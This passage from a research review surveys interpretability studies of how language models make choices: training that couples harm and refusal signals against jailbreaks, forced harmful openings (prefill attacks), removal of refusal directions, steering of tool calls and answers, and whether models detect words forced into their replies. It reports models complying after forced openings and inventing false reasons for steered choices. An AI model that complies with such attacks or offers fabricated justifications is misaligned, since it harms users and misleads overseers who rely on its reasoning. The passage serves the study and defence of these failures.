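The training method of Chua and colleagues, which links the harm signal to the refusal signal, is one possible remedy for a model that recognises harm and still complies. They call it HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. Two of its measurements come from the prompt. Let p be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let r be the similarity between the activation at the end of the whole prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

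max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − r)

where m is a target level. With m set to 0.5 for illustration, a request with p = 0.6 and r = 0.1 gives a loss of 0 + 0.4. The training then raises the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p) + max(0, r), which pushes both signals down to zero or below.

HARC applies the same losses to the averaged reply activations, using the reply-based directions. It recomputes all four directions every 200 steps as training changes the model. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests.

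This formula does not guarantee "coupling" because it only adds the two terms, so training can satisfy them by raising each signal separately, without making refusal depend on recognising harm. The harmfulness and refusal directions did become more similar in the trained layers, which is consistent with the intended link. A stricter test would be to change the harm signal in the trained model and check whether refusals change too.

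The method improved both the Llama model described earlier and Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 63.2% to 13.3%, compared with 25.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 9.1% to 2.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.9%.

The pattern was less clear in Qwen than in Llama. At layer 27, the cosine similarity was 0.30 between Qwen's prompt-based and reply-based refusal directions, and 0.69 between its reply-based directions for harm and refusal. A refusal vector built from Qwen's replies would therefore share much with the direction for harmful replies and less with the prompt-based refusal vector. The overlap between the direction that marks a written refusal and the state before the refusal depends on the model.

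Versions of HARC that trained only the prompt side or only the reply side reduced harmful replies by about as much as the full method, so it is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the reply-side training. Training both sides mainly helped avoid unnecessary refusals. All four attacks worked through the prompt, so they do not test whether the link would make a model refuse after a forced affirmative phrase. Someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

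Zhang, Wang and colleagues pursue a similar aim in *LLM-VA* by editing the model's weights directly. They found that the direction for answering a request was nearly perpendicular to the direction for judging it safe, and they aligned the two so that whether the model answers depends on whether it judges the request safe.

To counter forced openings, Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested this training in Gemma-2-9B with harmful openings of 500 tokens, the model refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the dataset, compared with 0% to 1.3% without the training. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) was 2.7 times as effective as standard preference training at making harmful tokens less likely between positions 20 and 100 of the reply. It also made models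 more resistant to forced openings.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models to respond to a request with a forced opening as they would without one. Training on the output text eliminated the extra compliance that forced openings caused on harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. Three other versions, which trained the model to match internal states between runs with and without the forced opening, failed because their losses were too small to train it. The losses may have been small because these versions compare activations at tokens that both runs share, and the causal mask prevents the forced words from changing the activations at any earlier token.

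## Choices that can be read and changed before the model starts to reason

Several experiments from 2026 build vectors from choices that a model made freely, using activations from just before it writes anything. Like the end-of-prompt vectors that Ye and colleagues tested, these vectors do not reflect any words the model has already written. They come closest so far to capturing the model's own decisions, but they may also reflect whatever in the prompts led to each choice.

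### Calling a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether a reasoning model calls a software tool or replies without one. They ran two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Each request comes with a list of tools, which may not include a suitable one. The researchers recorded each choice and trained linear probes to predict it from the model's activations just before the first word of reasoning and at later points.

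Before any reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dropped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, then returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched those at the end more than 80% of the time. The drop is unexpected if the model had already decided. The model may reconsider when it starts to reason, or activations at those tokens may mostly reflect the sentence it is writing.

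The steering vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on requests that led to a tool call and on requests that did not, both measured before the model starts to reason. The figures below show the percentage of 100 new requests on which the vector reversed the model's choice, at each of three increasing strengths.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls removed | Tool calls added |
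|---|---|---|
| Qwen, When2Call | 10 / 26 / 49 | 16 / 38 / 62 |
| Qwen, BFCL | 6 / 12 / 26 | 11 / 32 / 53 |
| GLM, When2Call | 10 / 9 / 11 | 3 / 13 / 21 |
| GLM, BFCL | 9 / 27 / 58 | 29 / 52 / 79 |

The steering strengths were 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM on BFCL, where they were 10, 20 and 30 because the activations were much larger. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices in any model or benchmark, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the reversals. Testing several control vectors would give stronger evidence than testing one, because Kwon's random vectors varied widely in their effect on refusal. The results for GLM on When2Call show that a choice can be easy to read but hard to change.

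Steering worked less well when Qwen answered without reasoning. At the highest strength on When2Call, it removed 18% of tool calls, compared with 49% when Qwen reasoned, and added 29%, compared with 62%. This gap could mean that the vector does more than alter a decision made before the reasoning, since a vector that did only that should work about as well when no reasoning follows. The gap could also arise because Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector while the model processed the prompt and at every token it generated, so they added it at more tokens when the model reasoned at length. The experiment therefore does not show when the vector has its effect.

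The steered reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool was set_volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it could not play the song. With the vector added, it still noted that the tool only changed the volume, but concluded that it should set the volume to 100 and called the tool.

Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered replies with the originals. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the 62 tool calls that steering added in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user intentions, and in the other 5 it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering removed a call, the reasoning more often contained lengthy hesitation. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen originally searched for one.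 Under steering, its reasoning treated the lack of a named state as a problem, and it asked the user for more information.

These justifications resemble those that Panickssery and colleagues saw after forcing a model's answer letter. They show that a model can produce plausible reasons for a choice an experimenter induced. But because the vector was also acting on the reasoning as the model wrote it, they do not establish that the model ordinarily chooses first and reasons afterward.

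### What a tool-call vector contains

In the BFCL test, the solvable requests and the requests without a suitable tool came from separate collections, so a probe could succeed partly by telling the collections apart. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han et al., 2026) reduced this problem by using pairs of prompts that differed in a single verb. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B tended to call a tool when asked to "write" a function and to reply in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept 500 pairs in which the verb changed the model's choice.

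They then copied activations from the "write" type of prompt into the "discuss" type. This worked only at the verb in early layers and only at the last token of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, copying the last token's activation made the model call the tool in every test pair. Adding the average difference between the two types' activations there raised the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

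The vector also worked on web searches, database queries and emails after the researchers adjusted its length. In long telecom support conversations, adding it produced a tool call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have written text, and subtracting it removed 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed 0.0% and 1.5% of these cases, respectively. Gong and colleagues altered one activation before any output, so their experiment gives much clearer evidence about timing than one that steers throughout the reply.

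The evidence is less clear on whether the vector captures only wording. A tool call in Qwen3 begins with a special token, and the model predicts that token from the same activation that the researchers changed. The signal was almost absent in the first fifteen layers and rose sharply in layers 20 to 23, so the vector could partly encode the upcoming token, much as the end of a prompt can encode an upcoming "Sorry". Testing on new tools and topics does not rule this out, because every call still begins with the same token.

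*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) partly checks this with vectors that determine which tool a model calls. At the last layer, directly raising the score of the desired tool's name worked at least as well as steering. At middle layers, steering switched more calls than raising the score did in three models, so those vectors seem to do more than promote a name.

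Gong and colleagues also found that their vector mostly reflects a signal against calling a tool, so its "call" direction largely represents the absence of that signal. The part of the prompt that explains the format of a tool call alone made a call almost certain. With the full prompt, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutrally worded requests and 0.004 for requests to discuss or explore. Requests to discuss something activated features associated with a tool being unnecessary, which made a call less likely. Disabling five of these features raised the call rate on such requests to 25.5%. Requests to write something largely did not change the model's existing tendency to call.

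A model may also call a tool because it finds a question hard, so a vector could capture that difficulty instead of the choice. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, separated difficulty from the choice to call a tool. They counted a tool as necessary if a model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Across four models, tool calls did not match this need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

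These mismatches let the researchers train one probe for whether a tool was needed and another for whether the model called one. Both probes were often accurate, but their directions were nearly perpendicular in late layers at the last token, so at least there, the direction for calling a tool does not simply measure difficulty. The directions overlapped more on arithmetic in some middle layers of the Qwen models, so a vector read there may mix the need for a tool with the choice to call one.

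Accuracy alone would not show whether a probe for a tool call mixes the model's decision with information about whether the tool is necessary. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes for whether a tool was necessary had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 before any output, even though the models often failed to act on that information. Probes for the call itself scored in about the same range in the experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues.

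### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that a model has settled on before it reasons. They tested five chat models on yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from given facts, an action is socially acceptable, or a statement about sport is plausible. The models wrote their reasoning and then chose option A or B. The researchers randomised which letter meant "yes" and grouped the prompts by whether the model's answer meant "yes" or "no".

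They read the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning, and computed a difference of means. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the eventual answer to new questions.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |
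| Social norms | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |

Logical deduction was also the task where written reasoning helped most. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, but barely changed it on anachronisms (87.4% and 87.8%). Cox and colleagues infer that models work out these answers during the reasoning, so there is less to read beforehand. This does not explain the result for the smaller Gemma model, whose accuracy on logical deduction was about 62% with or without reasoning. Its probe may have been weak because the model never had a firm answer.

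An answer that a probe can read early can still change. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But forcing the model to continue from reasoning that contained a mistake changed 52% to 78% of answers on anachronisms, even though the probes for that task were almost perfect. On that task, the early state strongly favors one answer, but contrary text can override it.

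The researchers tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding it at every token after the prompt. They compared it with random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to it. The direction reversed more answers than the random vectors in every combination. The gap was largest in the two biggest models, where random vectors had less effect. Strong random vectors tended to reverse about half the answers, as would happen if a disrupted model were guessing.

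When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often failed in one of two ways. In confabulation, the model invented a premise that supported the new answer, for example, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

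Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning under steering, since the model has to find a falsehood that fits the answer. But many replies were incoherent. Of the 200 replies they used to check their automated judge, the judge had initially labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. The sample combines all models and steering strengths, and incoherent replies became more common as steering grew stronger.

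When the written reasoning does not entail the answer, they take this as evidence that the answer does not depend on that reasoning. However, they also steered the tokens of the final answer, and acknowledge that this could have biased the answer directly. A bias towards one letter cannot explain the flips, because the letters were random. The vector must affect something closer to the meaning of the answer, even if it does so only at the final answer's tokens.

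The researchers also converted the directions into token scores to see which words scored highest. The top five tokens for "yes" on anachronisms included "impossible" in three of the five models. The top five for "no" on social norms included "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" in some of the Qwen models. Many of the other top tokens were unrelated fragments. The top tokens for Qwen 2.5 7B included no recognisable word for an anachronism, although its probe had an AUROC of 1.000.

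Cox and colleagues conclude that the directions represent general concepts, such as impossibility, which determine the answer to a particular question. If so, they resemble the harmfulness direction more than the refusal direction. Reversing the question would test this. If the model were asked whether a sentence is free of anachronisms, for instance, a vector for impossibility should favour "no", while a vector for the answer should still favour "yes".

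The findings did not carry over well to a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering reversed hardly any more answers than the baseline. Cox and colleagues suspect that a model trained to reason relies more on what it has written. Yet Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed up to 79% of choices in reasoning models, though they used different models and tasks and steered the prompt as well as the reply. They left GPT-OSS out of their steering tests because its mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the feed-forward blocks, would have needed a different technique. The weak effect in GPT-OSS-20B may therefore come from its architecture or the steering method rather than its training in reasoning.

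Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, give some evidence that reasoning models settle their answers after they start to reason. In several model families, they found that the answer typically changed during the reasoning from a series of passing guesses to a stable, confident choice. The change often happened in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and the remaining steps did not alter the answer's probability.

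An early leaning can also point to an answer that the model later rejects. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies, although the car has to be there. Jo then reran the model on its own replies and passed activations from just before the recommendation to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For six replies that went on to recommend driving, the oracle answered "walk" five times, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with a model that starts with the obvious answer and occasionally changes it while reasoning.

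### Steering the prompt or the reply

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) compares steering a model before and after it begins to write. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters. Three quarters of its layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrence, so they carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each token.

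Yap built the vectors from prompts meant to bring out high or low autonomy, not from free choices. Yap trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features at the last token and converted the probe's weights into a direction. The vectors may therefore partly encode an instruction to be independent.

In 50 tasks, the model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The table uses Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation.

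| Tokens steered | Strength | Questions to the user per task | Effect on questions (d) | Effect on other tool calls (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.04 | – | – |
| Generated tokens only | 1 | 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Generated tokens only | 2 | 0.74 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Prompt only | 1 | 1.52 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Prompt only | 2 | 0.24 | −0.64 | 0.61 |
| Both | 2 | 0.12 | −0.76 | 1.01 |

Steering only the generated tokens had no significant effect at either strength (p = 0.674 and 0.359 for questions). Steering only the prompt at strength 2 reduced questions (p = 0.0007). Yap concludes that the model commits to asking or acting while it processes the prompt.

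The effect was not statistically significant, which is a weaker finding than the "zero effect" that Yap reports. With 50 tasks per condition, the 95% interval around −0.20 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.2, so a moderate reduction is still possible. Steering the prompt at strength 1 did not reduce questions either, so the contrast depends on the results at strength 2.

The result still seems to conflict with that of Cox and colleagues, who reversed many answers by steering only after the prompt, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

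| | Cox and colleagues | Yap |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Yes or no, after written reasoning | Ask the user or act, over up to five turns |
| Architecture | Ordinary attention, 1.5 to 9 billion parameters | Mostly recurrent layers, mixture of experts, 35 billion parameters |
| Source of the vector | The model's own answers | Contrasting prompts |
| Strengths on generated tokens | Up to 20 | 1 and 2 |
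| Measure | Share of correct answers reversed | Number and type of tool calls |

Yap may have steered the generated tokens too weakly. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists a maximum strength of 5 for all prompt tokens in both a Gemma and a Llama model, but 50 in Gemma and 80 in Llama for all output tokens. A strength that works on a whole prompt may therefore be far too low for a reply. Strengths are not directly comparable between vectors of different lengths, but Yap's two settings cover only a small part of the range that might matter.

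The timing of the choice could also explain the difference. Steering only the reply cannot change its first token, so the steering starts too late if the opening words largely determine whether Yap's model asks or acts. In the yes-or-no tasks, the model answers only after reasoning, so the vector can influence the answer through many earlier tokens and is still active when the model writes it.

Yap attributes the early commitment to the recurrent layers, which would carry the decision forward from the prompt. Ordinary attention can have much the same effect, because it gives every later token access to stored information about the prompt. Gong and colleagues also found that changing the last prompt token controlled tool calls both in two smaller Qwen3.5 models with hybrid layers and in models with ordinary attention, so this control does not require recurrence. They did not steer the generated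 tokens, so whether recurrence makes later steering less effective is still open.

An experiment could separate these explanations by running both tasks on the same model and adding the vector to one part of the text at a time: the prompt, the reasoning or the final answer. Researchers would raise the strength for each part until the text began to degrade. If dose explains Yap's result, steering the reply should start to work at higher strengths. If the model commits early, no usable strength should change whether it asks or acts. If the yes-or-no flips depend on the answer tokens, they should disappear when steering stops just before the answer. Repeating the test in hybrid and ordinary models of similar size would show how much the architecture matters.

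### Leanings, difficulty and topic

All these vectors come closer than forced-output vectors to meeting the definition of a decision used here. But before any output, a probe can read at most how likely the model is to make a given choice. If a model calls a tool in seven of ten runs on the same request, the activation at the last token of the prompt is the same in all ten, so no probe can predict which runs will include a call.

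A probe that succeeds at that point therefore relies entirely on differences between prompts, which may include difficulty and topic. Such differences can mislead, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows for the related question of whether activations early in the reasoning predict a correct answer. The paper closely reconstructed an earlier positive result, but when it compared only runs on the same problem, the prediction fell to chance. The early signal had reflected which problem the model was solving rather than how a particular attempt was going.

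Another check is to predict the choice from the words of the prompt alone. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied whether a model would intervene or abstain. Its activation probes did only modestly better than a word-frequency classifier before the reasoning, and much better afterwards. But activations can contain more than surface features. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes applied before any output predicted difficulty better than word frequencies or prompt length did. The probes predicted GPT-OSS's success rate less well as the model reasoned more, which fits Cox and colleagues' finding that early probes were weak in the same model.

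A model may represent a problem's difficulty internally without that representation controlling its behaviour. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a probe that read a problem's difficulty from Qwen's activations at the prompt. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed its readings in later layers but did not change how long the model reasoned.

Yap found a similar gap between two probes at the same layer, one for eagerness to use tools and one for willingness to take risks. The probes fitted their labels almost equally well (R² of 0.792 and 0.795), and their directions were nearly perpendicular. Adding the tool-use vector increased tool calls other than questions to the user, while adding the risk vector left them unchanged or reduced them. The risk vector had an effect that its label doesn't suggest, although Yap calls its direction causally inert. It reduced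 questions to the user and left many tasks with no tool call at all.

The most thorough search for a useful vector of this kind is in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with only three million parameters on ChainSearch, an arithmetic game in which a player combines six numbers to reach a target. For instance, from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the model can reach 425 with 10 × 50 − 75. If it starts with 6 × 75 = 450, it can no longer reach the target without going back. Each step therefore has an exact label for whether a solution is still possible.

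Early in the model's own solutions, linear probes predicted well above chance whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then steered with the probes' directions, with differences of means, and with vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, position, strength and frequency of steering, but no setting consistently improved accuracy. In one set of tests on 256 problems, the best difference-of-means result corrected five wrong answers and made four correct ones wrong, while the best optimised vector corrected five and made three wrong. Steering did change the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked.

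Nwadike and colleagues warn that a direction a probe can read may not be the best one for steering. This also applies to the tool-call and answer directions, though correctness is harder to steer towards than one of two options. Pushing a model towards "yes" is enough to settle a yes-or-no question, but pushing it towards "on the right track" does not determine which two numbers it should combine next.

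## How models tell forced words from words they intended

If a model leans towards an answer before it writes, it may later be able to compare that leaning with the words in its reply. When the two disagree, its activations could carry a mismatch signal separate from both the decision and the wording, and a steering vector built from forced text could pick up that signal. Researchers can look for it by forcing a word into a model's reply and then asking the model whether it intended that word.

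### Asking a model whether it meant a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could tell whether it intended a word by rereading the sentence and estimating again what it would have said. It could also use its activations from before the reply, which contain its prediction of the next word. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey added a vector for the forced word to the activations of the sentence. This left the text unchanged, so a model that used only the text should still have said it didn't intend the word.

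Each vector was the activation from a prompt where the model was about to discuss the concept, minus the average activation over many other prompts, so the vectors did not come from forced outputs.

Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words and measured the apology rate, the share of replies in which the model called the word accidental or unintended. In Claude Opus 4.1, adding the matching vector lowered this rate over a range of layers, most strongly just past the middle of the model. When the model accepted a word, it often invented a reason for having thought of it. Lindsey did not count a reply as an apology if the model claimed the word and then backed away from its explanation, so the drop includes some half-hearted acceptances.

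The effect depended on the word and on the timing. Lindsey compared the matching vector with vectors for random other words, to check that the model was not accepting forced words merely because something had disturbed its activations. Adding the matching vector after the forced word, during the follow-up question, did not similarly reduce how often the model rejected the word. The injection does not necessarily erase the sentence, since Opus 4.1 could still copy it exactly at moderate strengths in a related test.

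Among the nine released Claude models Lindsey tested, apologies dropped most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and less in many of the others. Lindsey used the layer and injection strength that worked best for each model, which tends to exaggerate the effect, but measured the drop from the lower of the apology rate without an injection and the rate with a random word.

Other researchers have challenged a different experiment in the same paper, in which a model has to say whether someone has injected a "thought" into its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that three open models could not reliably tell altered activations from odd prompts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that two large open models could notice an injection but could not reliably identify the concept. The online post *Introspection or entropy* reports tests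 of 14 open models in which injections made confident yes-or-no answers less certain, even for questions such as whether the Earth is flat.

A general push towards uncertainty could also reduce apologies, but it should do so with any injected word, so the comparison with random words partly protects the forced-word experiment from this criticism. The critics' results still make it risky to assume that open models would behave like Opus 4.1.

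In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced the opening of ten open models' replies to harmful requests, then asked the models Lindsey's question. Where the forced opening changed whether the model refused, the models still called an average of 25.3% of the replies intended. Qwen3-14B did best, calling 12.7% of its forced replies and about 87% of its natural ones intended. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters called forced and natural replies intended at similar rates, or called the forced ones intended more often.

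When these models disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety. Removing the refusal direction from their weights brought the difference between forced and natural replies close to zero, although removing a random direction usually reduced it too. The models may have been judging whether they should have given the reply, rather than recalling what they had been about to say. Lindsey's random words are harmless, so models can't use safety to judge whether they intended them.

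### A topic stored in the user's question

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied intended topics in Llama-3.1-70B. They wrote eight pairs of prompts, each with an open request and a specific one. In one pair, the open request is to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the specific request is about haggis.

They sampled 50 replies to each open request. In all eight pairs of base and chat models, the chat model's replies covered fewer topics and repeated the most common one more often. The chat model therefore has a strong leaning before it writes, though not necessarily a fixed choice.

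G. and Lindsey then took an opening such as "Haggis is" from the chat model's reply to the specific request. They forced this opening after both the specific request, where it fits, and the open one, where it usually departs from the model's preferred topic. They measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which rises as the model becomes less certain of the next token. Over tokens 6 to 300 of the reply, the chat model's entropy was higher after the open request in all eight pairs. The pattern reversed in the base model, perhaps because the forced topic narrowed a question that the base model would have left open.

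The chat model had written the openings itself, so an unfamiliar style does not explain the higher entropy. But a direct request for facts about haggis might lead to more predictable text than an open request, whatever the model had planned. The base model's reversal counts against this explanation but does not rule it out, because training as an assistant could have made replies to direct requests more uniform.

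To test whether the model could report the forcing, G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply. The model answered the request, analysed its answer and gave a verdict on whether the start had been forced. G. and Lindsey then changed what the model could look up about the user's request. For every token, an attention block stores a key, which affects how much weight later tokens give that token, and a value, which is the information passed on to them. G. and Lindsey replaced the keys and values of the open request with those of the specific one. They could do this after the answer was complete, so the answer's activations did not change.

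| Answer to the open request | Stored entries after the change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Topic the model chose freely | From a request for a different topic | False report of forcing in 8 of 8 pairs |
| Forced topic | From a request for that same topic | Forcing missed in 5 of 5 pairs |

A pair counts as a false report if the change worked at one or more of the times tested. The change worked in five of the eight pairs when it was made from the first generated token. The researchers ran the opposite test only on the five pairs where the model reliably noticed short forced openings. Before the change, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four topics.

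G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic on the user's tokens and compares it with the answer. But replacing the entries stored for those tokens also replaces the question. If the model has written about pizza and the stored request is now about haggis, the model could notice that the answer is off topic without any record of an earlier choice. Likewise, it could accept a forced answer about haggis because the answer fits a stored request about haggis.

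When the stored entries were left unchanged, the model detected forced topics that were valid answers to the open request, so it does more than check relevance. It may have compared the topic with its preferred one, or picked up on how abruptly "Haggis is" answers a request to think of a food. A stricter test would use two wordings of the open request that make the model favour different foods, and swap the stored entries between them. Any food would still answer either request, so a changed verdict would be better evidence of a stored leaning.

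The chat model also processed its own writing differently without being asked about it. When five chat models were given one another's replies to 20 questions, each had lower entropy on its own text than on the others'. The base version of Llama showed almost no difference. Among chat models, this gap was absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) at about 70 billion.

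In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the advantage was essentially absent in the base model. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn, and later training stages extended it to text elsewhere. Forced text may therefore leave a stronger mismatch signal in a large chat model than in its base model.

### Noticing forced text and reverting to a preference

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a behavioural study of the same ability in frontier models. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) started with 1,527 low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings.

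The researchers then supplied text that argued for one of the options. They put it in the model's reasoning, in about the first 25 words of its answer, or in an earlier turn of the conversation. They recorded whether the model finally rejected that option. Separately, they asked it to say, without reasoning first, whether it had written all of its earlier text.

When asked this question, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of the forced texts that opposed its preference, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. Averaging these detection rates with its 100% success rate on natural text gives a balanced accuracy of about 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The most favourable prompting tested raised detection to 95% for forced reasoning.

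Noticing the text and reverting to the original preference often happened one without the other. The table gives the share of Opus 4.5's replies in which only one happened.

| Location of the forced text | Noticed it but followed it | Reverted without noticing it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all models, locations and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and reverting was only 0.08. Anthropic's models detected the forcing much more often when another model rephrased the forced reasoning, but the rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether they reverted. A model detected the forcing less often when the researchers imitated its own responses from a few examples.

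Reverting depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. Opposition multiplied the odds of reverting by 6.5 to 32.4, depending on the model. At 6.5, a 10% chance of reverting would become about 42%. Opposition had a smaller effect on detection, multiplying its odds by 1.7 to 3.7 in three of the four models that detected forcing better than chance.

Some of the effect on reverting comes from how reverting is measured. A model that ignored the forced text and answered the question again would be counted as reverting whenever the text opposed its preference, and as complying whenever the text agreed. Reverting is evidence that the preference survives the forced words, but a model can revert without recognising that the words came from someone else.

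In longer transcripts, some of the models' apparent recognition of their own writing came from accidental clues. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the test software had added to another model's messages, and removing the tags changed how often it disowned those messages. Some models were also more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own programming transcripts from others' well but was close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

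### Intention or probability

All of these models might only be estimating how probable the forced text was. A random word is improbable after almost any sentence, so a model could call it an accident for that reason alone.

Lindsey's injections rule out an estimate based on the text alone, because the text did not change. The model could still be making a new estimate from the altered activations. If the sentence's activations now suggest "bread", that estimate may also be "bread". Lindsey likewise describes the likely mechanism as a check on how likely the output was given the earlier activations. In a control, the vector is added after the forced word, which shows that having the concept present only at the later question is not enough. This control does not distinguish a stored prediction from a new estimate, because both would draw on the sentence.

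The Llama experiment addresses a different version of the objection, that the model could have based its verdict on how surprising the words seemed when it first read them. A token with probability p has a surprise of −log p, or about 4.6 nats when p is 1%. G. and Lindsey found directions in the chat model's activations that track surprise, and steering along them changed the entropy of its output. But replacing the stored entries after the answer changed the verdict without changing any surprise recorded in the answer.

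G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the replacement into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy, and a remainder. The first part did not change the verdict, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. The verdict therefore does not depend on the surprise signal they identified. The model could still estimate again, just before the verdict, how well the answer fits the request.

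Wang, Mahajan and colleagues did not examine activations, so their study cannot distinguish a stored intention from a probability estimate. They compared text that supports a preference with text that opposes it to check whether models merely notice an unusual opinion, but this comparison does not make the forced and natural texts equally probable.

Probability is hard to rule out as an explanation because, in ordinary use, it separates a model's own text from other text almost perfectly. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compared human summaries of BBC news articles with summaries by the model under test. When Llama-3.1-8B could see the original prompt, a linear classifier on its averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.9999, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, had an AUROC of 0.992. Without the prompt, the AUROC for perplexity fell to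 0.479, about chance, but the classifier's was still 0.992.

The activations thus contain a sign of authorship that perplexity does not capture. This sign probably reflects style. It is unlikely to be a stored intention, because without the prompt the model has no article to summarise and no plan to compare with the summary. Forced text can therefore differ from natural text in style, content or fit with what the model was about to say, and we cannot tell from a detector's success which difference it used.

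Even if a model stored a prediction of the next word, that prediction might not be its decision. In another of Lindsey's tests, adding a concept vector to a sentence's activations made models name a related word when asked what they were thinking about. In Opus 4.1, this worked best about two thirds of the way through the model, but adding the vector at that layer did not make the model accept a forced word as intended. The internal state that most readily produces a word may differ from the one the model uses to judge whether it meant that word.

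### Mismatch in a steering vector

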